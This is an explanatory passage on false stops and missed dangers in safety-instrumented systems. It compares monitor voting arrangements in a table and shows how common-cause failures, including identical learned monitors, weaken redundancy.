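A safety system can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* observes that fail-safe design can make false stops more likely, because the system also shuts down when one of its own parts fails or loses power. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during the restart as consequences of false stops.

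The voting rule determines how many missed dangers and false alarms the system produces. In the table, each monitor has 0.1 hidden failures a year, and engineers test all the monitors together once a year. Each monitor also raises two false alarms a year, each lasting a day. All failures and false alarms are independent. The figures for missed dangers use Lundteigen and Rausand's approximations.

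| Arrangement | Chance of missing a danger | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 2 a year |
| Either of two can stop the system | 0.3% | 4 a year |
| Both of two must agree | 10% | 1 in 46 years |
| Two of three must agree | 1% | 1 in 15 years |

Letting either monitor stop the system suits a railway signal, where a false stop only delays trains. Two-out-of-three voting is better when stopping is itself dangerous, since it reduces both false stops and missed dangers compared with a single monitor. Requiring both monitors to agree before the system stops makes missed dangers more likely, so it is hard to justify unless the danger is minor.

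Voting protects less well against both missed dangers and false stops when the monitors' errors have shared causes. If 10% of hidden failures and 10% of false alarms affect all three monitors at once, the chance of missing a danger rises from 1% to about 1.3%, and false stops become nearly four times as frequent, at one every four years. Three copies of one learned monitor make the same misjudgements, so voting corrects none of them.
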